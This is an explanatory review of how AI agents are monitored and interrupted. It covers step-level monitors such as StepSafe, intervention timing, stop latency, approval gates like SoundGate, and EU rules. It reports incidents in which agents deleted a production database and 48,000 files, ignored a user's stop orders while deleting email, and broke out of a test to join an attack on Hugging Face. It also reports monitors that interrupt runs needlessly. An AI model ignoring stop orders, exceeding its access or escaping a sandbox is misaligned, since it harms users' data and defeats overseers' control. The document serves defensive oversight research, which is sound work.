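| Stage | Storage example | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
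| Before s | Steps 1–3 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From s until just before b | Steps 4–5 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At b, if h comes later | Step 6 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between b and h | None | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At h | Step 7 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Asking a question is the best response while the agent's actions could still have an innocent explanation, but by step 7 it scores as badly as doing nothing.

Scoring each run as a whole would create a problem. If the monitor correctly let steps 1 to 3 pass but then missed the deletion, it would lose credit for all its answers, including the correct ones. Gu and colleagues instead compare each answer with others that the monitor gave at exactly the same point:

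advantage = the answer's score − the average score of the other answers at that point

Suppose the monitor answers four times at step 4, with two Continues, one Ask and one Stop. The Ask has an advantage of 1 − (−1 − 1 + 0.5)/3 = 1.5, the Stop has 0.83, and each Continue has −1.17. Training makes the monitor more likely to ask and less likely to continue. Its behavior at step 7 doesn't affect this comparison.

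Safe steps greatly outnumber dangerous ones, so a monitor can learn to let every step through. A model trained only to imitate the label on each step, where 85% of the examples were labeled Continue, failed to stop 67.1% of unsafe runs in time. StepSafe's training therefore gives safe and dangerous steps equal total weight.

### How StepSafe learns to hold back

Gu and colleagues used the monitor's own false alarms to learn when actions are safe, because a label can include the reason an action is dangerous, but a safe step has no violation to explain. When at least three similar false alarms have come from at least two runs, the monitor writes a rule describing when that kind of action is harmless. The training software keeps the rule only if it would classify as harmless at least half of a sample of those false alarms and none of the similar real violations it is tested on.

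During training, a second copy of the monitor, the teacher, receives the labels and these rules. It rates each word of the monitor's reasoning, and training reinforces the words that the extra information makes more likely. This also helps when all the monitor's answers at some point are the same, because their advantages are then zero and comparing them provides no training signal, even if every answer is wrong.

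The researchers also had GPT-5.6 write 512 unsafe runs, each with a harmless twin. The two runs are identical until the boundary, where they differ in one detail, such as a permission or a recipient. In a twin of the storage example, the employee might authorize the token before the agent uses it. The correct answer on every shared step is Continue, because an alarm there would also stop the harmless twin.

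Gu and colleagues tested whether StepSafe could make such distinctions, using 327 pairs of runs from existing benchmarks. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe run of the same task. The smaller version of StepSafe judged both runs correctly in 75.5% of pairs, compared with 68.2% without the teacher and 36.4% for the original Qwen3 model.

### Scoring against the harm step

Gu and colleagues evaluate timing by measuring how far each intervention is from h, rather than checking whether it falls between s and h. They argue that the start of the window is subjective, because it depends on when someone considers the evidence sufficient, while the irreversible action fixes the end. The recorded runs also had few agent actions before h, so counting steps back from h showed differences in timing more clearly.

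The table shows how often monitors failed to act by h and how often they left safe runs alone.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs left alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| StepSafe, larger version | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepSafe, smaller version | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| Original Qwen3-4B | 33.3% | 64.1% |
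| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |

Of the openly available monitors compared, StepSafe best balanced catching unsafe runs with avoiding false alarms. ShieldAgent missed far fewer unsafe runs, but only because it flagged most runs, safe or unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol missed fewer unsafe runs and raised fewer false alarms than either version of StepSafe, without StepSafe's training. The smaller version of StepSafe raised a false alarm on one in five safe runs. If only 1% of runs were unsafe, about 96% of its alarms would be false.

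The smaller version first intervened exactly at h in 29.7% of unsafe runs, one step early in 29.4%, and two or more steps early in 19.5%. It intervened late or not at all in 21.3%. The larger version missed only 10.9%, but it intervened before h in about 60% of runs.

It is debatable whether those early interventions were mistakes. Gu and colleagues class any intervention two or more steps before h as early because, they argue, it either stops actions unrelated to the harm or reflects a false alarm. But training gives full marks to a question at step 4 of the storage example, three steps before the deletion. The evaluation would count the same question as early if the monitor rated the risk at 50 or more out of 100. An overseer protecting irreplaceable data might prefer a monitor that asks at step 4 to one that waits until just before the deletion.

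The harm step, h, is not entirely objective either. People disagree about whether a sent email is irreversible, and here a language model decided. To check the labels, the researchers compared the share of unsafe runs each monitor flagged at any point with the share it flagged by h. For 12 of 14 monitors, the two shares differed by at most 2.3 percentage points. This suggests that the labeller did not often place h too early, but the comparison would not reveal an h placed too late, because late alarms would then count as timely.

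The stage-by-stage scores had a modest effect. In a simpler version of the training, Gu and colleagues compared them with a reward that only distinguished intervening from continuing. The monitor's first Stop came exactly at the boundary in 30.7% of unsafe runs with the stage-by-stage scores, and in 26.5% with the simpler reward. Its overall ability to separate safe runs from unsafe ones barely changed. All these tests used recordings, so they don't show what a live agent would have done after an interruption.

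### Do people agree on the moment?

An experiment with human annotators provides some support for Gu and colleagues' claim that the start of the window is subjective. In Modgil (2026), *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, three people independently reviewed the same 56 actions by a Claude-based coding agent fixing a bug in astronomy software. They marked where the agent should pause, reflect on alternatives or clarify something before proceeding. They were told that intervention should be the exception.

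One annotator initially marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification. The annotator seemed to have been labelling the type of step, so Modgil discarded those answers and had the annotator start again with clearer instructions. In the final results, the three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. Only six actions were flagged by two annotators, and none were flagged by all three.

There were six matches between pairs of annotators, and about 4.6 would be expected if they had placed the same numbers of flags at random. Even when Modgil ignored which kind of intervention each person chose, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.047, barely above chance. The annotators of *PreAct-Bench* reached a much higher alpha, 0.464, but they were judging a different question.

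Modgil also tested four kinds of automatic trigger on the coding run, and none matched the annotators well. The paper gives detailed figures for only two.

| Trigger | Example | Result on the annotated run |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a modelled emotion | Pause when modelled frustration reaches 0.7 out of 1 | Fired on 73% of actions |
| Emotion combined with recent actions | Reflect after three identical calls in five actions, with at least two errors | Poor match |
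| Word patterns in the agent's reasoning | Pause when the tone suddenly worsens | Poor match |
| Language model as judge | Apply the annotators' instructions to each action | Flagged between 0% and 32% of actions for each type of intervention, with a best F1 of 0.22 |

The judges scored low partly because people disagreed with each other. Modgil compared the judges with the annotator who had flagged eight actions. By the same measure, the other two annotators would have scored 0.43 and 0.26, even if they didn't have to choose the same type of intervention. The judges were also inconsistent. Two runs of Claude with identical settings scored 0.545 and 0.222 on when the agent should reflect.

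The frustration trigger had a different problem. Modelled frustration was supposed to fade over time, but Modgil later discovered that the software had never applied this decay and had no rule that could lower frustration when the agent made progress. These faults kept the alarm on almost constantly, so it was weak evidence about the agent.

Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, repeated the test on 20 runs with the decay working. The trigger still fired almost continuously when actions came a second apart, and almost never when they came a minute or more apart. A modified trigger that fired only when frustration rose past the threshold went off at most three times per run, but its alarms still did not reliably match the moments people had chosen.

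The evidence on human agreement comes from one run and three people, so the true level of agreement could be much higher or lower. The agent also fixed the bug in the end, so there was no harm to prevent and no last step at which to prevent it. The annotators were judging when help would be useful, and several moments may have been equally good. In the storage example, they might disagree about whether to step in at step 4 or step 6 but still agree that step 7 was the last chance. An overseer can handle such differences by learning when a particular user tends to step in, or by setting a deadline based on h and treating the earlier part of the window as a matter of preference.

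### Do language models step in too soon?

A language model acting as the overseer may time its interventions differently from a person. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared people and language models as teachers of a simulated student, played by a small language model. The teachers watched the student's reasoning appear 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once with a message. In the comparison with people, 25 participants each saw six of 30 brain teasers, and four language models worked through the same set.

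People intervened in 74% of cases and the models in 94%. On average, people intervened after seeing 74% of the student's reasoning, and the models after seeing 24%. When the student would have reached the right answer alone, people still interrupted 37% of the time and the models 72%.

A second version of the test showed the teachers the student's complete reasoning and whether the answer was right, then asked whether and where they would have stepped in. The models now intervened later and left all the successful students alone. But the test had already told them which students needed help, which a live overseer never knows, so this may not show that they can time interventions well when given enough information. People changed their behaviour much less, and sometimes intervened to praise a correct answer or point out a flawed step.

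These results are about helping a student reason, so applying them to overseeing agents is an inference. Students can learn from struggling with a problem, which gives a teacher a reason to wait that an overseer may not have. The student also could not delete anything, so the worst result of waiting too long was a wrong answer to a riddle.

Language models can also intervene too rarely. In Modgil's coding run, GPT-5.4-mini never flagged an action, whether it saw only the agent's last three thoughts or the whole trace so far. The instructions may explain some of the difference from Teo and colleagues' results, since Modgil told the judges that intervention should be rare. But when Teo and colleagues told their models to intervene only if truly necessary, their results changed little. A developer using a language model as an overseer would need to test its timing on traces from the agents it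 will watch.

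## How long an intervention takes to stop an action

An overseer can choose the right moment to step in and still be too late, because people take time to react and software takes time to stop. An intervention prevents an action only if

lead time > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to give the order + stop latency

Lead time starts when a usable warning arrives, and stop latency starts when the stop order is given. The last preventable step marks the deadline as a position in the trace, and this condition expresses that deadline in seconds.

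Suppose the storage agent takes ten seconds per step. It opens the file containing the borrowed token at step 5 and deletes a volume at step 7, so the overseer has 20 seconds. The table gives invented times for a person and for a program that stops any agent opening another project's credentials.

| Stage | Person | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 s | 0.1 s |
| Understand | 15 s | 0.2 s |
| Decide | 5 s | 0.1 s |
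| Give the order | 2 s | 0.1 s |
| Stop latency | 3 s | 3 s |
| Total | 30 s | 3.5 s |

The person's intervention takes effect ten seconds too late, and would still be seven seconds late if the agent stopped instantly. The program intervenes in time, but it cannot determine whether the employee authorized the token, so it will also stop some agents that are doing what they were asked.

A fast stop mechanism doesn't help if nobody uses it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a February 2026 accident at a Massachusetts station in which a man fell and became caught at the bottom of an escalator. A marked stop button was within reach, but riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later.

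Average times can also mislead. If an overseer needs 10 seconds in half of cases and 50 seconds in the other half, the average is 30 seconds. A lead time of 35 seconds is longer than that average, but half of the interventions would still come too late.

Research on automated driving measures how long drivers take to retake the wheel, but those times transfer poorly to agents. A driver can look at the road, already knows the controls, and feels the car respond at once. People who park by hand reassess and correct their steering every 100 to 500 milliseconds, according to *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2025). The storage overseer has to read several entries in a trace, work out what a token permits, and perhaps ask a colleague on another project. But the overseer can be given more time than a driver on a motorway, because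 software can hold a deletion for hours while a person decides.

### Where the time between steps comes from

Unless a tool is slow, an agent spends most of the time between steps generating its next response. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this time for models playing six kinds of video game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. The games kept running while each model chose its next move from a list. The paper scored each model's progress in the game from 0 to 100.

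| Model | Average response time | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.52 s | 13.51 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | 1.60 s | 5.95 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 7.72 s | 2.44 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 18.97 s | 1.51 |

Jev is a decision model, which scores a fixed set of options instead of writing text. The other three are language models. An agent that writes long commands or whole files would probably take longer than these figures.

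An overseer who reacts to the result of one step has roughly the model's response time before the next action. With GPT-6.1-sol that is about 19 seconds, which may be enough to read a short result and press a button. With Jev it is half a second, which is too short for anyone to read and judge a trace. During this time the overseer has to predict the action, because the model has not finished writing it. Once it has, software without an approval gate starts the action almost immediately.

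Some actions follow one another without the model generating anything in between. A model can request several tool calls in one response, and a single command can start a script that deletes thousands of files.

A language model acting as the overseer also takes time to respond. If GPT-6.1-sol watched an agent built on MiMo, and the agent's tools returned instantly, the agent could take 11 more actions before the first verdict arrived.

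By then, the verdict might also be out of date. Pan and colleagues distinguish response latency, which is how long the model takes to answer, from action age, which is how long passes between the observation and the moment the action is applied:

response latency = response time − observation time

action age = application time − observation time

In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model received the state of the board. Its answer took 824 milliseconds, longer than the 667 milliseconds between the game's updates, and by the time the snake turned, the move was fatal. A stop order can also be out of date by the time it takes effect. If an overseer tries to stop a deletion by ordering the software to cancel "the current action", the agent may have already moved on to taking a snapshot, and the order would cancel the snapshot instead. Orders that identify a specific action avoid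 this mistake.

Pausing the environment helps a capable but slow decision-maker. When Pan and colleagues paused the games during each response, GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev in five of the six games. An approval gate helps a reviewer in much the same way, by putting the pending action on hold.

When nobody can pause the action, an overseer can do the slow thinking beforehand. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections in paused copies, and write instructions for Jev to follow. They adopted new instructions for a game only if these raised the score on a separate set of tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, still less than a quarter of the maximum, with no help from the slower model during play. A person or a slow model might similarly oversee an agent by studying past runs and writing rules for a fast program to apply, but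 the experiment tested players rather than overseers.

### Reported cases

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), PocketOS founder Jer Crane wrote that the agent deleted the data in nine seconds with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, with no request for confirmation. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that, according to Crane, customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

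Crane later said that the data had been recovered. Business Today reported this in an article updated on April 27, so the recovery took about three days at most. The deletion turned out to be reversible, but the recovery came too late for customers who had needed the records in the meantime.

Nine seconds would have been too short for almost any human response. A person would have had to notice the call, recognize that it affected live data, and order a stop. Even then, shutting down the agent might not have helped, because it had already sent its only request and Railway was carrying out the deletion.

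Business Today reported that the agent encountered a credential mismatch before it deleted anything, which was an earlier warning sign. Requiring a person to approve deletions would have removed the time pressure. Crane complained that Railway did not even require typing "DELETE" to confirm, but this step protects data only if a person has to do it, because an agent could type the word as easily as it sent the request.

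The second case is less certain because it rests on one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. According to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, the developer claimed in September 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds.

TechRadar's *I broke something* explains how an agent could have deleted live files. The developer had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten of eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a test folder that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location. These junctions pointed to the live files. The clean-up followed them and deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted.

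At a constant rate, the agent deleted about 468 live files per second. The number lost before a stop takes effect is

files lost = deletion rate × time until the deletions cease

| Time until the deletions cease | Live files lost | Live files saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 470 | 47,750 |
| 15 s | 7,020 | 41,200 |
| 60 s | 28,090 | 20,130 |
| 103 s | 48,218 | 0 |

A stop that worked after 15 seconds would have come too late for about 7,000 files but would have saved more than 41,000. When harm is gradual like this, an intervention that comes too late to save the first file can still be worth making. In the PocketOS case, one request covered everything, so there may have been nothing left to save once Railway had acted on it.

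The real rate may have varied, and the order of the deletions also matters. The clean-up also destroyed the copies stored in Git, which kept the project's earlier versions. A stop after 15 seconds might have let the developer restore all 7,000 files if those copies were deleted last, but not if they were deleted first. Claude Code's undo feature would not have restored files deleted by shell commands, because it covers only changes made with the agent's editing tools, as Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* reports.

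Noticing the problem within 15 seconds would also have been difficult. Cleaning out a test folder was part of the job, so an overseer could have predicted the action correctly and seen no reason to object. The folder contained links to live files, and a program could have checked for those before the clean-up began and warned the overseer.

In other cases, people take days to notice what an agent is doing. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability broke out to the open internet, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face's own defences stopped the intrusion but, as Perez explains, the company did not know where it had come from. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI identified its own agents as the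 likely source on July 20, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A stop button that worked ten seconds faster would not have helped OpenAI, because nobody there knew there was anything to stop.

### Stop controls that leave some actions running

It is easy to underestimate how long a stop takes, because a control can report success while the action is still running. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls in six agent frameworks, which are ready-made software for building agents. Most of the tests used short fixed programs with no language model, so the failures in those tests came from the software rather than from an agent's decisions.

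Khan judged the controls by what a user would reasonably expect. No action that needs approval should happen during an approval pause, and a rejected action should never happen. Resuming a run should not repeat an action, and no action should take effect after the software reports a cancellation or timeout. None of the six frameworks met all these expectations.

| Failure | What happens | Where Khan found it |
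|---|---|---|
| Parallel action | One action waits for approval while another, started in the same round, goes ahead | All five frameworks that can ask for approval beforehand |
| Repeated action | The software reruns a step from its beginning after approval, including actions it had already completed | Two of the five frameworks tested |
| Action after cancellation | The user sees that the run is cancelled, but a tool finishes its work anyway | All six, in at least one configuration |
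| Action after timeout | The software reports that time has run out, and the action then takes effect | Three of six |

In a fourth framework, CrewAI, the action also finished after the deadline, but the software reported the timeout only after the action had finished. One of the others, OpenAI's Agents SDK, does not let developers set a time limit on a kind of tool it cannot interrupt, so they at least learn about the problem before the agent runs.

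In the parallel-action failure, the storage agent might ask for approval to delete volume 3 and, in the same round, send a request to close the backup account. The framework pauses the branch that contains the approval request, but the other branch continues. The backup account may be closed before the employee has read the question, and rejecting the deletion would not restore the account.

To find out when actions go ahead during a pause for approval, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, a widely used framework. All 577 actions scheduled for the same round as the approval request went ahead during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later rounds did, and neither did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval in the workflow.

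No overseer could react fast enough to stop the action, because it takes effect before the framework returns control to anyone who could respond. In one demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the test program delivered its scripted rejection. Varying the pause from zero to two seconds did not change the outcome.

Some frameworks can repeat an action when a paused run resumes because of how they save progress. If, in one step, an agent charges a customer's card and then asks for approval to send the receipt, resuming the run can charge the card again. Three frameworks avoid this by recording what they have completed.

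Actions that happen after a cancellation often come from worker threads, which run a tool separately from the main program. Cancelling the main program does not necessarily end the thread. In Python, the same tool can stop cleanly or keep running, depending on how the developer set it up, and the person cancelling has no way to tell which it will do.

### How often this happens

The parallel-action failure can occur only when the agent requests the actions together. Khan tested four models in LangGraph on three tasks chosen because they tended to produce such requests. The consequential action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate was 44% for GPT-4o, 19% for Llama 3.3 70B, 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for DeepSeek's model.

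These percentages measure how often the models made parallel requests on those tasks. The test put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another, so every parallel request led to the failure. The percentages are weak evidence of how often the failure happens in ordinary use. On customer-service tasks that Khan had not written, none of 71 groups of calls that included a consequential action also included a harmless lookup, although GPT-4o put two consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 groups. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs that called for two separate consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying people, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. GPT-4o is old by late-2026 standards, and newer models may behave differently.

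Khan also found 13 public reports of related problems from users of three of the frameworks. Some described repeated work or runs that continued after cancellation, but none described an action that went ahead while its user was deciding about another. Users may not notice when this happens, but for now the evidence that it happens outside Khan's tests is weak.

### An external gate

Khan's proposed repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every consequential action must pass through before it reaches the outside world. The agent's software submits each action with the name of the run and a key that stays the same if the action is repeated. SoundGate then makes these checks in order:

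1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released an action with the same run and key, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If a reviewer has rejected the action, it refuses it again.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a reviewer decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

The framework may still start actions in parallel or rerun a step, but those actions cannot take effect without a release. If a worker thread keeps running after a cancellation and submits the storage agent's deletion a minute later, the first check rejects it.

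With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 runs produced an action during the approval pause. The design should guarantee this when every action goes through the gate, so the result mainly confirms that the program works as intended. In a separate test of whether the gate interfered with legitimate work, it released all 20 approved changes that the agent submitted in 20 customer-service runs, typically delaying each by about one millisecond. Khan also checked the gate's logic with mathematical proofs and exhaustive searches. The testing and checking exposed two errors, one of which could have released the same action twice.

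The guarantee no longer holds if a tool can act without going through the gate. An agent that finds an access token and can run its own commands might contact a cloud provider directly, even if the developer has connected the official deletion tool to SoundGate. To prevent this, Khan has the operating system block every network connection except the one to the gate. That stops direct requests to a cloud provider, but deleting local files needs no network connection, so the case of the 48,000 files would have required separate restrictions on writing to disk.

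SoundGate shortens stop latency for actions it has not yet released. It cannot recall an action after release, so the overseer depends on the cloud provider to stop it. If SoundGate fails, the agent's software must refuse to act, which is inconvenient but safer than letting actions through unchecked.

### What the law and the Singapore principle require

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The system must then halt "in a safe state". The article sets no limit on how long stopping may take. Perez points out that such requirements also tend not to specify who may stop the system, when they may stop it, or what counts as a safe state.

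These duties do not apply yet. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products already subject to EU safety laws.

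Many agents will fall outside Article 14 even then. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common kinds of agent by the rules they trigger. Agents that screen job applicants or judge people's creditworthiness are high-risk. Coding agents appear only under other duties, such as transparency and product security. Coding agents were involved in both the PocketOS deletion and the alleged loss of 48,000 files, so Article 14 would probably not have required a stop button in either case.

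Binding rules are uncommon elsewhere too. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. He also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and kept 1,213 of them. The models found no stop in about 80% of those. Where someone could have stopped an agent but did not, they usually lacked technical capacity rather than legal authority. Reports of harm are a skewed sample, since an agent that someone stops in time may never cause a reportable incident.

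The 2026 Singapore Consensus goes further than the EU's rule, although it is guidance and not law. Its principle of interruptibility is that people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point, and that the agent should be unable to tamper with the controls. It assigns the work to different parties:

- The agent's developer builds controls that operate outside the model's reasoning, with several levels of response from slowing the agent down to ending the run.
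- The organization using the agent decides how serious a problem must be to trigger each level.
- Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for reversing its effects where necessary.

An incident in February 2026 shows why the controls should not depend on the model's cooperation. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email after it had worked well on a test account. It began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued despite her orders to stop, according to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*. Revoking the agent's access to the mailbox does not require the model to read or obey anything, unlike a written order, which the model has to interpret.

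Developers can aim for the principle's "at any point" but can't promise it, because nobody can pause a request that another company's server has already carried out. Reversing the request depends on a backup or on that company's help.

### Stop, pause or hold

An overseer who interrupts an agent must choose how much of its work to interrupt. An emergency stop ends the run. A temporary pause prevents new actions until someone lets the agent continue. A selective hold holds back only the doubtful action and any that depend on it.

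| Response | What can continue | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Requests already dispatched | Work left half finished |
| Temporary pause | Requests already dispatched | The agent resumes with outdated information |
| Selective hold | All work that does not depend on the held action | The overseer misses a dependency |

Suppose the storage agent is moving test results from volume 5 to an archive and has proposed deleting volume 3. It also plans to remove volume 3 from a configuration file and email the employee that the space is free. An emergency stop could leave the test results split between two places, so reaching a safe state might mean letting the agent finish moving the current file. A pause would delay the move for no benefit. A selective hold would let the move continue while the deletion, the configuration change and the email wait for a decision.

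The software can do this only if it can identify which actions depend on the deletion. SoundGate does not identify them. It holds each action that the developer has marked as needing approval and lets the rest continue, so the agent could announce that the volume was gone while the deletion was still waiting for approval. A developer could prevent this by listing the dependencies in advance, or by holding every action that changes data or sends a message. The second option is simpler, but it would also hold some actions that do not depend on the deletion.

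The choice also depends on what the overseer doubts. If the only question is whether volume 3 contains anything valuable, holding the deletion is enough. If the agent has used a credential that nobody gave it, all its other actions become suspect, and a full stop makes more sense. A full stop is also better when a script is already deleting files, because a gate that holds the agent's next action doesn't stop a command that is already running.

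A pause is useful when the overseer needs time to investigate and expects the agent to continue, but conditions may change in the meantime. If a colleague saves new accounts to volume 3 during an hour-long pause, an agent that resumes from its old list of volumes could delete those accounts. The agent should therefore check the volume again before acting, and the reviewer's approval should cover the volume's current state.

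Herrmann uses a self-parking car to illustrate other kinds of intervention that leave an automated system able to resume. A driver might halt the car until a group of children has passed, take over and park by hand, or tell the car to keep farther from a tree this time. The equivalents for the storage agent would be pausing it while someone checks a volume, deleting the volume by hand, or withdrawing its permission to delete for the rest of the run. Herrmann counts only temporary changes like these as interventions, and excludes emergency stops because they end the process completely.

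In Herrmann's scheme, the system automatically returns to normal after a certain time or event, so users don't have to remember to switch it back. That is sensible for a parked car waiting for children to pass, but dangerous for a pending deletion, which would go ahead because the reviewer was away. Khan tested the opposite rule with SoundGate, in which a separate timer rejects any action still waiting when it expires. In the test, the timer expired after half a second, and the gate then rejected the action even when a valid approval arrived later.

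## Whether intervening improves the result

An overseer can stop the storage agent in time and still leave the company worse off. The agent may have been about to finish the job correctly, or it may react to the interruption by doing something worse. Whether an intervention helps depends on how the run would have gone without it, which the overseer never sees.

### The gain from intervening

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compare the outcomes of the same tasks with and without intervention. Let p be the share of runs that fail when nobody intervenes. Let r be the share of those failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d the share of the otherwise successful runs that it breaks. The change in the success rate is

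gain = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervening therefore raises the success rate only if

p > d / (r + d)

If an intervention rescues 20% of the runs that would have failed (r = 0.2) and breaks 10% of the runs that would have succeeded (d = 0.1), it improves the overall result only when the agent would fail in more than one third of runs without it. If the agent would fail in 30 of 100 runs, the intervention rescues 6 and breaks 7, for a net loss of one. If the agent would fail in 40, the intervention rescues 8 and breaks 6, for a net gain of two.

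The accuracy of the overseer's predictions affects the gain through r and d:

r = share of failing runs flagged × share of those that the intervention rescues

d = share of successful runs flagged × share of those that the intervention breaks

Suppose a predictor flags 90% of failing runs and 10% of successful ones, and interrupting the agent rescues 5% of the flagged failures and breaks half of the flagged successes. Then r, the share of failing runs rescued, is 0.045, and d, the share of successful runs broken, is 0.05. Intervening would raise the success rate only for an agent that fails more than 53% of the time. A perfect predictor would reduce d to zero, but intervening still wouldn't help an agent that cannot use the correction, because r would also be zero.

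The formula gives every success and failure the same weight. If preventing a failure is worth H and breaking a success costs C, the threshold becomes

p > (d × C) / (r × H + d × C)

When a failure is 100 times as bad as a broken success, the threshold in the first example falls from 33% to 0.5%. An overseer guarding the company's only copy of its accounts might therefore accept an intervention that lowers the overall success rate if it prevents some disasters.

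### An accurate predictor that lowered success

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model, the critic, to predict whether an agent was going to fail. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training. They then connected it to three agents. Whenever the critic predicted a chance of failure above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could do this up to three times per task. The researchers tried both responses with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, which made four versions.

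The tasks were questions that require combining several facts (HotPotQA), general assistant work such as web research (GAIA), and simulated household chores (ALFWorld). The last column gives the range across the four versions.

| Tasks | Agent's model | Success alone | Success with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
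| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.0% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No version beat the unassisted agent on HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax lost at least 26 points on both. Intervention helped only on the household chores, where all three agents usually failed. The largest gain there was 2.8 points, which Vasudev and colleagues treat as evidence only of the effect's direction, because the experiment could not reliably detect changes smaller than about 4 points.

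In every HotPotQA run that the intervention broke, the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps. In one run, the question was which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer immediately, but the critic interrupted it. The agent then began searching, which triggered more interruptions, and it ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax gave no answer in 46.1% of its HotPotQA runs with intervention, compared with 3.3% without.

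Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the gain from intervening is limited mainly by how well an agent uses corrections, and that better prediction would add little. As evidence, they estimated the gain from intervening only in runs that had failed without help, as a perfect predictor would allow. On HotPotQA, the gain was between 4.0 and 7.7 points. Since d is zero in that case, dividing the gain by the failure rate gives r, which is 18% for Qwen and 11% for MiniMax.

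However, the critic also seems to have been much less accurate in live use than its AUROC suggests. In one batch of 100 HotPotQA tasks, it intervened at least three times on 78, although Qwen had solved 58 of the 100 alone. It must therefore have repeatedly interrupted at least 36 of those 58. In another comparison, Qwen succeeded on 51% of tasks with the critic and 49% with equally frequent random interruptions. The experiment is good evidence that a high score on recorded runs does not make a critic safe to deploy, but weaker evidence about what a critic that stayed accurate in live use would achieve.

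Before deploying a critic, Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without intervention. In their pilot on household chores, Qwen failed 89.3% of the time, with r at about 12% and d at about 56%:

threshold = 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) = 82%

gain = 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 = 0.047

The full test also showed a gain, though a smaller one. But a failure rate above the threshold just means that the agent succeeded more often with intervention, so the pilot is in effect a small trial whose result held up in a larger one. The threshold would be more useful if r and d stayed the same on other kinds of task, because a developer would then need to measure only the failure rate on those tasks. Vasudev and colleagues have not tested this and doubt that it would work.

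They suggest that running a task twice and keeping the better result is often a safer use of computing power. With a perfect judge choosing between the two results, this would have added 6.7 to 11.0 points on HotPotQA. The method suits question answering, where a bad answer can be thrown away, but an agent that deletes storage volumes would have to make both attempts on a copy of the account.

### Allowing for luck

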